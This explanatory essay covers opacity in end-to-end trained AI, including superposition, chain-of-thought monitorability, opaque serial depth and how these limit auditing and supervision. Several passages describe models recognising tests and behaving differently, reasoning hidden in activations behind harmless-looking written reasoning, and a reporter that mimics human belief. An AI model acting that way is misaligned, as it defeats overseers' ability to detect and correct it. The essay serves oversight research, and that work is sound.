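# Why AI systems trained end to end are hard to audit and supervise

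## What end-to-end training, opacity and oversight mean

In end-to-end training, an automatic procedure adjusts every part of an AI system together to improve one final score. The intermediate steps have no targets of their own. Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, are trained this way. Many can complete hard tasks, but their intermediate steps need not mean anything to a person. This makes it harder to check a system before release, monitor it in use or explain an accident afterwards. The problem is usually called opacity, the degree to which people cannot tell, from the evidence available to them, how a system reached its output.

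### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output the probability that the photograph contains a cat. Layers of simple units do the calculation. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the answer on. The weights, with a few added constants, are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The numbers the units produce are called activations, and they change with each input, while the parameters stay fixed in ordinary use.

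Training starts with random parameters and a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the outputs are. Write θ for all the parameters, f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, and y for the right answer. The loss is then an average over the training examples:

L(θ) = average of error( f(x; θ), y )

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves that parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For example, a toy network might have one parameter w and predict w·x, with squared error as the loss and a single training example, x = 2 and y = 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so raising w slightly will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 2.6, the prediction 5.2 and the loss 0.64. Real training does this repeatedly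 on small batches of examples, adjusting billions of parameters at each step.

The training procedure is much easier to understand than the network it produces. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning course often have to program the procedure themselves. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes deep learning as an automated search for a function that fits the data, and the function it finds as formally precise but largely unintelligible. The formula for the loss suggests one reason. It includes the final output and the right answer but not the activations in between, so two networks with the same outputs get the same loss even if one is much more tangled inside.

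### A speech recogniser built two ways

Engineers have built speech recognisers both with and without readable steps, which allows a comparison of the two designs. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes the older design as a set of separate components. One turns the sound wave into short frames of acoustic measurements. An acoustic model scores which phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) the frames probably contain. A pronunciation lexicon links phonemes to words, so that n-ay-f leads to "knife". A language model, trained separately on written text, scores how plausible a string of words is. A search then looks for the word string C that maximises P(X | C) × P(C), where X is the sound. The acoustic model and lexicon supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second.

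Suppose this system transcribes "pass the knife" as "pass the night". An engineer can check the phoneme scores to see whether the acoustic model gave t a higher score than f where the speaker said an f. If the phonemes are right, the lexicon may have a bad entry for "knife". If the entry is fine too, that leaves the language model, which the engineer can test on text alone. The components pass information to each other in notations that people invented, so an engineer can check and repair the system at each connection between them.

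An end-to-end recogniser replaces all this with one network. It takes in frames of audio and outputs letters or fragments of words, and training adjusts all its parameters together to raise P(C | X), the probability of the correct transcript given the sound. It has no phoneme scores, lexicon or separate language model. When the system mistakenly writes "night", the engineer has the recording, the wrong word, and between them activations to which nobody assigned a meaning. Letters are also harder than phonemes to match to moments in the recording. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that an engineer can match the phonemes of "knife" to particular frames of audio, but it is unclear which frames belong to the silent k.

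An end-to-end network still does the work of the components it replaced. A speech recogniser trained on transcripts, for example, learns their habits of phrasing, so its parameters contain an implicit language model. Engineers who want to combine the recogniser with a language model for a different subject area often have to estimate the implicit one first and subtract its influence. One technique sets the output of the sound-processing part of the network to zero and treats the remaining predictions as those of the implicit language model. Finding this model is a small research problem, whereas in the pipeline the language model was a separate component that anyone on the team could test.

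Engineers had good reasons to make this trade-off. Hand-built stages can introduce errors, for instance when a lexicon lists pronunciations that speakers do not use. On Switchboard, a standard test of telephone conversations, the best end-to-end system in the 2023 survey got 5.4% of words wrong, against 6.6% for the best system of the older type. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) observes that a single network is also more compact, which makes it easier to fit on a device. The older pipeline was not fully transparent either, because its acoustic model was by then a neural network, and people could read only what passed between the stages. Prabhavalkar and colleagues accept that the newer design loses modularity, which might have helped to explain what a model does.

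### Language models

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unreadable" might split into "un", "read" and "able". In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. The loss is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. To lower its average loss, the model has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to work things out, but the loss does not specify how the network should do any of this.

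A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each pass produces one token, which the software adds to the text before running the network again. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before producing a token. Generating more tokens gets around this limit, because each new token becomes input for the next pass. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before it answers. A model can also carry out several steps in its activations without writing them out, which researchers call latent reasoning. The chain of thought may therefore leave out or misdescribe part of the computation. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer.

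After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a scorer grades the attempts, for example by running tests on code or comparing an answer with a known solution. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. In outcome supervision, the grade depends only on the final result, so the chain of thought has no target of its own, like the missing phoneme stage. In process supervision, the scorer also grades each intermediate step. Chains of thought start out readable because pretraining used text that people wrote, but outcome supervision alone does not reward the model for keeping them readable.

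Researchers who study a network's activations use the term "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If the thousands of activations in a layer are taken as the coordinates of a point, "this text is in French" may correspond to how far the point lies along a particular line. A "circuit" is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Neither features nor circuits come labeled, and features often do not match single units, partly because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

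### Secrecy, inexperience and mismatch

People call a system a black box for several reasons, three of which Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished in 2016. The owner may keep the system secret, the person looking at it may lack the technical training to understand it, or mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions may not match the way people reason. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), a thesis on AI in medicine, uses her three categories.

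When a system is opaque because its owner withholds information, disclosure solves the problem. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, describes nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, though fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. The company had these figures all along, and outsiders could have understood them without knowing how the model worked. Similarly, Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending for American courts, if its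 owner gave them access. When reviewers lack the training to understand a system, they can bring in an expert.

Neither remedy resolves the mismatch. Several companies publish the full weights of their language models, and anyone can download them, run the model and record every activation. Experts who do this still cannot generally explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. The discussion below focuses on this kind of opacity because it remains after the owner has disclosed everything.

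Cofone concludes more broadly from the insurance case that algorithmic opacity is a governance problem with governance solutions. He grants that deep learning is hard to explain fully, but engineers can still report what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs. He is right, and those reports would have been enough for nH Predict. But error rates measure how a system behaved in the cases somebody counted. They are much weaker evidence of how it behaves in conditions nobody tested, or of whether it behaves differently under test, and these cases worry the people who oversee the most capable models.

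The philosopher Paul Humphreys had earlier described a version of this mismatch in computer simulation. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, quotes him as calling a process transparent when a person can break it into modular steps and accept each one both separately and in combination. The speech pipeline comes close to that. Many computer simulations do not, because most of their steps are not open to direct inspection, as Humphreys wrote in a passage of his 2004 book reproduced in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to X if X, given X's nature, cannot know them all.

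The word "essentially" is less final than it sounds. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) treats the impossibility as practical, a result of limited time, money and computing power. Humphreys himself allows that new mathematics could remove a simulation's opacity by giving scientists a solution they can follow. He also borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg that fits neural networks fairly well. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data, but it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Similarly, full access to a network's small parts does not give people the concepts they need to understand the whole. In later work discussed in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys wrote of the "representational opacity" of deep networks, whose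 representations are spread over many units and unfamiliar to scientists.

Whether a system counts as opaque depends largely on which of its elements are relevant. If every multiplication counts, any large program is opaque and the term stops being useful. Greif makes relevance depend on what the observer wants to know. For an overseer, the relevant elements are those that bear on whether the system will do something its owners or the public would object to. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees with Humphreys and Burrell, arguing that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations. If he is right, better-trained auditors with more time would not remove that opacity, and the systems themselves would have to be changed.

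*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes opacity about a network's predictions from opacity about how training produced the network. Researchers with full access to the learning mechanism still cannot explain much of what happens during learning, which again suggests that access is not the main obstacle.

### What overseers need to see

*Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. Oversight covers auditing before use, monitoring while a system runs and investigation after an incident. Checking that feeds back into training should have a separate name, supervision, because it changes the system as well as observing it.

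An auditor has time and can choose the inputs, but has to predict how the model will behave in situations that have not arisen yet. Test results alone are weak evidence if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Taylor and colleagues call this evaluation gaming and regard it as a growing threat. Auditors therefore ask for white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. Taylor and colleagues consider white-box methods promising but too immature for most safety-critical uses.

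A monitor, which may be a person or another AI system, has to judge each action quickly and cheaply. Seeing only the actions is enough when the harmful ones are obvious. For anything subtler, the monitor needs the chain of thought, which Taylor and colleagues consider the most informative signal at present, though under significant pressure. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a system's behaviour from its reasoning, actions or activations. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in OpenAI's experiments, a weak monitor did better when it could read the chain of thought, and that extra computing time then helped it more. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends monitoring the chain of thought but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

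Supervision has the stricter requirement that the supervisor must judge the work well enough to grade it, since training will optimize the model for that grade, including any mistakes in it. Grading only the results is easier but leaves the steps unexamined. Grading the steps, known as process supervision, requires steps that somebody can read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges that process supervision may also mean training the chain of thought directly, which could make it less useful to a monitor.

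Investigators work backwards from a single event and need a record of it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares them with air-crash investigators, who have flight recorders and wreckage, and complains that language models have nothing equivalent. This slightly overstates the problem, because developers can log the prompts, the chain of thought and even the activations, and can often run the same input again. But a flight recorder stores altitude and airspeed, which investigators already understand, while a log of activations is useful only to someone who can interpret it.

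Several kinds of evidence bear on how far opacity limits auditing and supervision. Theoretical arguments can establish what training does and does not require of a network's inner steps, but not what a particular network ends up doing. Controlled training experiments, which vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, can show cause and effect, though usually in models smaller than those in commercial use. Reverse engineering can show in detail how one network carries out one task, but it takes so much labour that it is hard to know how typical the result is. In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, so the findings can be checked against a known answer, but it is unclear whether naturally occurring flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Measurements and incidents from frontier models concern the systems that matter most, but there is rarely a comparison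 group, and outsiders mostly see what the developers choose to publish.

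## Theoretical reasons why end-to-end training yields unreadable steps

A network trained with a loss that ignores its intermediate steps could still settle on steps that people would recognise. Theorists have several reasons to expect otherwise, though some of these show only that training does not favour readable steps, which is weaker than showing that it works against them. One result points the other way. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can do only a limited amount of computation before they have to write something down.

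### Many internal codes earn the same score

The simplest case is a network with two layers and no activation rule between them. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W1 to give the hidden activations h, and the second multiplies h by W2:

output = W2·h = W2·W1·x

Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Replace W1 with R·W1 and W2 with W2·R⁻¹. The output becomes

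(W2·R⁻¹)·(R·W1)·x = W2·W1·x

The two networks produce the same output on every possible input, so their loss is also the same, and no amount of extra data could distinguish them. But the hidden activations have changed from h to R·h.

Suppose a toy network scores loan applicants. Its two hidden units hold income a and debt b, and its second layer computes 2a − 4b, so an applicant with a = 5 and b = 2 scores 2. An invertible matrix R can change the hidden units to hold a + b and a − b instead. If the second layer's weights change to −1 and 3 to compensate, every applicant's score stays the same. This applicant's hidden activations become 7 and 3, and the score is still −7 + 9 = 2. An auditor who expected to find income in the first unit would read 7 instead of 5. With a thousand hidden units, R has a million entries, and almost every choice of them mixes each unit's original quantity with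 all the others. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which favours some of these arrangements over others. However, rotating the activations leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, and a rotation is enough to mix income with debt.

Real networks do apply an activation rule between many of their layers, and this removes most of the freedom. If the rule replaces negative numbers with zero, the swap still works when R reorders the units or multiplies a unit by a positive number, but it fails for sums and differences. When an applicant's debt exceeds their income, a − b is negative, the rule turns it into zero, and the second layer cannot recover the original value. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe such a layer as having a privileged basis, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single units. They also point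 out that parts of a transformer have no such rule. One of these is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, so the main channel between layers keeps much of its freedom.

This kind of scrambling hides information without destroying it. If the loan network represented income before, it still does, as a direction in the activations that anyone who knew R could read off. In other cases, the outcome does not constrain the intermediate step at all. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a two-step task in which the first step looks up a bit in a hidden table with D entries and the second outputs zero whatever the bit was. Predicting the final output perfectly takes no training examples, but learning the first step takes a number that grows with D. For any learning method given fewer than D/2 examples, there is a distribution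 of inputs on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting the first step wrong in a quarter or more of cases. The task is contrived, but it shows that a system can produce perfect final outputs without learning the intermediate steps.

Researchers in the 2010s hoped that models would learn "disentangled" representations from the data itself. In such a representation, changing one underlying factor, such as the colour of an object in a picture, changes only one part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. Let z be a list of two or more independent factors. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same probability distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends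 on every component of z. For example, if z has two factors that each follow the same bell curve, their scatter plot is a round cloud, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives the same cloud with the factors mixed. f(z) could have generated any pictures that z could have generated, so a method that has only the pictures cannot tell which set of factors is the real one.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method, and without labels there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models. They leave open the possibility that real data has structure that a suitable assumption, built into the model, could exploit. The theorem also applies only loosely to language models, because text contains the words "income" and "debt", and training a network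 to predict those words somewhat favors keeping the two apart. So the theorem shows that readability depends on assumptions or labels, and language may already supply some of them.

### Joint training changes what a component does

Even when engineers start with components that have clear jobs, joint training tends to make those jobs less clear. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the slopes for gradient descent, works backwards from the final error, so the correction to each component depends on what later components do with its output.

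In a hypothetical driving system, a sensor module reports the gap to the car in front, and a controller multiplies the reported gap by a factor v to set the speed. The module multiplies its raw signal, 2, by a parameter u, which is 1, and so correctly reports a gap of 2. The right speed is 1, but v is 0.4, so the system chooses 0.8. Only the controller is wrong. With squared error as the loss, the slope of the loss is −0.8 for v and −0.32 for u. After one training step of size 0.1, v is 0.48 and u is 1.032. The speed is now 0.99, which is almost correct, but the module reports a gap of 2.064. Training has made an accurate module slightly inaccurate because this helped to cancel the controller's error. If the engineers had trained the module against measured distances, u would have stayed at 1.

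A 2022 essay by Ought, a research non-profit, builds a general argument around this effect. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based, where people break a task down and supervise each step, to outcome-based, where they supervise only the final result. People already rely on process when they have no record of outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. A careful reviewer of medical studies likewise clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each one for randomisation and bias, discards the weak ones and combines the rest. Many AI systems fall between process-based and outcome-based. For example, a system might search the web, extract passages and summarise them in separate stages, but learn to write its search queries from ratings of the final answers.

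The essay's main technical example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human games or built-in rules. It has three networks. One turns observations into an internal state, another predicts the next state from the current state and a move, and the third estimates the value of a state and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to maximise reward and keep them consistent with one another, so the internal state need not correspond to a board position that anyone would recognise. The design appears to contain a readable model of the world, but its labels describe what the designers intended, and an auditor who relied on them could be misled.

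Ought prefers process-based systems partly because many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, offer no outcomes to train on, and partly because a capable system may learn to game its outcome measure. But Ought worries that end-to-end training is an attractor, a state that systems drift into and seldom leave. A team starts with meaningful components, tracks one overall metric, and backpropagates through everything to improve it, and the components lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both went this way. Ought suggests that the process-based approach could also be an attractor, though a weaker one, if one component checked every proposed change and rejected those that raised the score but blurred another component's role.

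In a comment on the essay, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people running a system would install such a check when they would face strong pressure to optimise for results. He thought lower cost was a more likely reason for modular systems to prevail. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to go from camera images to motor commands, or it could join a general vision network to a general action network through a shared description of objects. The second option could be much cheaper, because many other products would share the cost of training the two networks. Another reply in the thread was that operators have their own reasons to care about process, since a system tuned only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

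Vendrov was right about reuse, but so far reuse has done little to make systems more readable. Companies adapt one large pretrained model to many jobs, and that model is itself an end-to-end network. He had noticed this possibility and was unsure whether such adapted models should count as process-based. Systems in which several models and tools exchange ordinary text are closer to what he described, because an engineer can read that text.

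### What it costs to train without steps

Ought claims that end-to-end training can almost always do better on a given metric. For the training data, this is nearly true by definition. Joint training could always leave the components unchanged, so the best jointly trained system cannot have a higher training loss than the system it started from. It is less clear whether joint training is the better choice after accounting for data and testing.

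*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) looks at driving, where failures must be extremely rare. A tester needs on the order of a million examples to distinguish a system that fails once in a million cases from one that fails twice in a million. If a system has meaningful parts, testing them separately can take far fewer examples. Suppose a crash happens only when three separate detectors all miss the same vehicle, and each misses one vehicle in a million. If earlier misses raise the probability of a further miss by no more than a factor of 1.1, the chance of all three is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low to confirm by driving. If each detector gets through a million test examples without a miss, and the same factor of 1.1 holds, testers can be 99% confident that the joint failure rate is below about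 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The argument depends mostly on that factor. Fog or an unusual vehicle could defeat several detectors at once. A detector that misses one vehicle in a million will fail about once in a million examples, which is far too few failures to measure how often the others fail with it. Engineers therefore have to justify the factor from what they know about cameras and radar. They can do this only if each part has a known job, and an end-to-end network has no such parts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, also had to assume that the whole system almost never fails while all its parts are working.

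Later theoretical work shows that learning can also be harder from final results alone than from every step. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers a computation that applies the same rule T times. If a learner is shown every step, the number of examples it needs does not depend on T, as long as the set of candidate rules is not too flexible. With only the final result, the number can grow in proportion to T, so a hundred-step task might take a hundred times as many examples as a one-step task. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that, under standard assumptions, finding some simple rules from results alone can be computationally intractable even with enough examples, although learning to predict each step is easy.

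These results describe worst cases, and experiments with step-level feedback have tested how far the advantage carries over to real models. But the results count against the idea that dropping the steps always helps. They also fit the way developers build language models, starting with human text that contains many worked steps. The advantage exists only where somebody can supply the steps, though, and nobody can write down how they recognise a face. A developer with plenty of data may also choose to train without the steps, even if that is less efficient.

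### More features than units

Superposition is a stronger reason to expect unreadable activations, because a network can sometimes reach a lower loss by tangling features together. Elhage and colleagues studied it in very small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list.

The smallest case stores two features in one number. If the features have strengths x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, the network stores h = x₁ − x₂. It then estimates x₁ as h and x₂ as −h, replacing negative values with zero. If only the first feature is present, at full strength, h is 1 and the network recovers (1, 0). If only the second is present, at full strength, h is −1 and it recovers (0, 1). If both are present at full strength, they cancel and the network recovers (0, 0) instead of (1, 1).

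Sharing one number between two features works well when the features are rare. Suppose each is present a tenth of the time, independently, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both are present in only 1% of cases, and the average squared error over both features is about 0.003. If the network instead used the number only for the first feature and guessed the average for the second, the error would be about 0.031, roughly nine times as large. When both features are always present, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.33 against 0.083 for the dedicated number. Training on a loss of this kind will therefore tend to pack rare features together, and most of the things a language model has to represent, such as a particular person or place, are absent from most text.

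Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature in the pentagon activates its neighbours at about 0.31 of its own strength. The network can filter out this interference by subtracting a small constant before it replaces negative values with zero. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so spaces with many dimensions have much more room for features.

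An auditor who inspects either of the pentagon's two hidden numbers finds a mixture of several features. Researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated features polysemantic, and such units seem to be the norm in large language models. Sharing also affects the weights, which can appear to connect two overlapping features even if the connection does nothing useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these spurious connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining how a model works in general.

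Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would generalise from toy networks to real ones. Superposition makes features hard to find, but it also depends on them being rare, which can make it possible to recover them. Mathematicians have long known that a sparse signal can often be reconstructed from fewer measurements than it has components. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Sonnet, the toy results helped prompt attempts at dictionary learning, which searches a model's activations for a larger set of directions that each have one meaning.

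### A trained reporter can inherit the problem

An auditor might train a second network to read the first one's activations and answer questions about them, rather than search for features by hand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real diamond. The predicted video would look normal, but the network's activations might contain the information that the diamond was gone, since the network had to work out the theft to predict the video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted to train a "reporter" to extract this information when asked whether the diamond was still there.

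The training examples have to be cases that people can label, and two very different reporters would do equally well on them. An honest translator finds the part of the activations that represents the diamond and reports it. A simulator of human belief predicts what a person watching the video would think and reports that. Both give the right answer when the camera works. They differ when the camera shows a false image, but then the person is fooled and cannot provide the correct label. If a few such cases enter the training data with the label "still there", the simulator gets the better score. More labels of the same kind would not help, because each records what a person believed.

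Training might still produce the translator if it were simpler or took less computation than the simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered training methods that reward simplicity and low computation, and looked for cases where training would still produce the simulator. For example, the network's concepts might be so different from human ones that translating them is harder than imitating a person. Their work shows that good answers to questions people can check are weak evidence about the answers to questions they can't check, and those are the questions people need a reporter for. Because the search was deliberately for the worst case, it does not show that ordinary training would usually produce a simulator. Ought briefly mentions this line of work and sees task decomposition as a complement to it, because the more of a system people understand by construction, the less they have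 to rely on a reporter.

### What a transformer cannot do silently

The arguments so far concern activations, but the transformer's design also forces some of a language model's computation into the text it writes. During a forward pass, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the token the model produces. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues, any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which people can by default understand.

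Complexity theory supports the first half of this claim. It describes a computation as a circuit of simple gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that circuits of constant depth can reproduce a transformer's forward pass if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A longer input allows more gates side by side, but no more steps in sequence. If a widely held but unproven conjecture is true, a single pass therefore cannot exactly solve large enough instances of some familiar problems, such as systems of linear equations. The proof does not cover a model that reads its own output, as it does when it writes a chain of thought.

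*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies tasks that involve tracking a changing state, such as following five shuffled cups through a long series of swaps. A fixed number of layers cannot handle these tasks at every length, but the number required grows only with the logarithm of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that 32 layers are enough for sequences of 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000. So a large model could in principle do a lot of this work without writing out any steps. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but in their experiments, trained networks needed close to the theoretical depth.

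*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns the idea into a measure that researchers can calculate for a given model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between one readable point and the next. Adding n numbers counts as about log₂ n operations, because pairs can be added at the same time. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound on depth ranges from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

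A rough formula for standard transformers comes from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*:

depth ≈ L × (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and S the length of the input, with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the width adds only 320 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Developers have mostly improved models by means other than adding layers, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

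Other designs would loosen the limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, and its depth rises with each loop. A latent-reasoning model feeds its activations back in place of a token. If the 80-layer model did this for a thousand steps, its opaque depth would be nearly seven million. With a memory that stores activations between conversations, the depth would have no fixed limit. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that any design that trains in parallel as well as the transformer does would face similar limits. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to keep the bottleneck. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) puts this in some doubt, since it describes a model that carries hidden activations from one token to the next but still trains on all positions in parallel. The change may be modest so far. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's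 chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Opaque depth also depends on a judgement about what people can read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if DiffusionGemma's intermediate states count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

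Low depth does not guarantee that the text is honest or even intelligible. A model could learn to use words in private senses, or write harmless-looking reasoning while the rest stays in its activations, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. Pretraining on human text works against private meanings. Ordinary training does too, because backpropagation stops where the model samples each token, so gradients from later layers cannot adjust an earlier word. Sheffield and colleagues worry that backpropagating through the words would erode their meaning, though they have not tested this. Reinforcement learning still influences the text, but mostly by selecting among things the pretrained model might have written anyway.

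### Whether opacity is necessary or only unprevented

Separately trained networks often develop similar features, which suggests that their internal codes are not completely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have found matching units in many networks, and that curve detectors appear reliably in sufficiently sophisticated vision models. The loss permits endless codes, but the data, the architecture and gradient descent together seem to favour a much smaller set. This gives researchers some hope of reusing what they learn from one network on the next, but the shared features may still be unfamiliar. As Elhage and colleagues observe, a network that predicts protein shapes may depend on some chemical structure that scientists have not yet discovered, and a second network could learn the same one.

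The theory does not show that opacity is necessary. Training can scramble a readable code without changing the score, so the readable code would have scored just as well. Superposition favours a tangled arrangement because units are scarce, but a large enough network could give every feature its own unit. Even a method that nobody specified can be decipherable, as it was for a small network that learned modular addition. Still, training on results alone does little to make a network readable, and adding more results cannot distinguish between two networks that agree on all of them. Readability therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as human text, targets for the steps, or a limit on how much the network can compute between one written word and the next. Each of these can reduce performance or require extra labour, and none guarantees that the hardest things a capable model does have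 an explanation short enough for a person to follow.

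## How competence and opacity each add to the risk

A network that nobody understands may still be harmless if it can do very little. Competence therefore adds to the risk separately from opacity. Competence here means how hard a task a system can complete, whether or not anyone wants the task done. A developer can reduce the risk from competence by restricting what the system can do, and the risk from opacity by making the system easier to inspect.

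### Attempts, completions and misses

A simple formula separates the two contributions:

expected undetected harm = attempts × chance of completion × chance of not being caught in time

An attempt is any occasion when a system starts doing something its owners or the public would object to. The cause could be a malicious user, a mistake, or an aim that training produced by accident. Competence mainly affects the chance that the system completes the attempt, and opacity mainly affects the chance that overseers fail to notice it in time to prevent the damage. The formula counts harmful completions, so any that are much worse than others need more weight.

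Suppose there are 10 attempts. All the numbers here are invented. A weak system completes 5% of what it starts, and a capable one completes 80%. Overseers miss 10% of harmful actions when they can follow the system's steps, and 50% when they can't. The expected number of undetected harmful completions is then:

| | Readable (10% missed) | Opaque (50% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (5% completed) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
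| Capable (80% completed) | 0.8 | 4 |

Competence multiplies the harm by 16 and opacity multiplies it by 5, but those ratios depend on the numbers chosen. More importantly, the two effects multiply, so the same degree of opacity causes more harm in a more capable system. Making the weak system readable prevents 0.2 harmful completions, while making the capable one readable prevents 3.2. A readable system can still be dangerous. Analysts can read the code of an ordinary computer virus line by line, but it can do a lot of damage before they read it.

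The number of undetected completions depends on the chance of missing attempts that would succeed, which may differ from the average chance of missing an attempt. Suppose a system makes five clumsy attempts, each with a 20% chance of completion and a 10% chance of being missed, and five careful ones, with chances of 80% and 90%. Both averages are 50%, and multiplying them gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 undetected completions, but the correct total is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.7. An overseer who catches half of all attempts may therefore be catching mostly those that would have failed anyway.

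### A dangerous rule about asthma

A pneumonia model from the mid-1990s illustrates opacity with little competence. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The models could only output a prediction. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of patient characteristics, and 50% for guessing.

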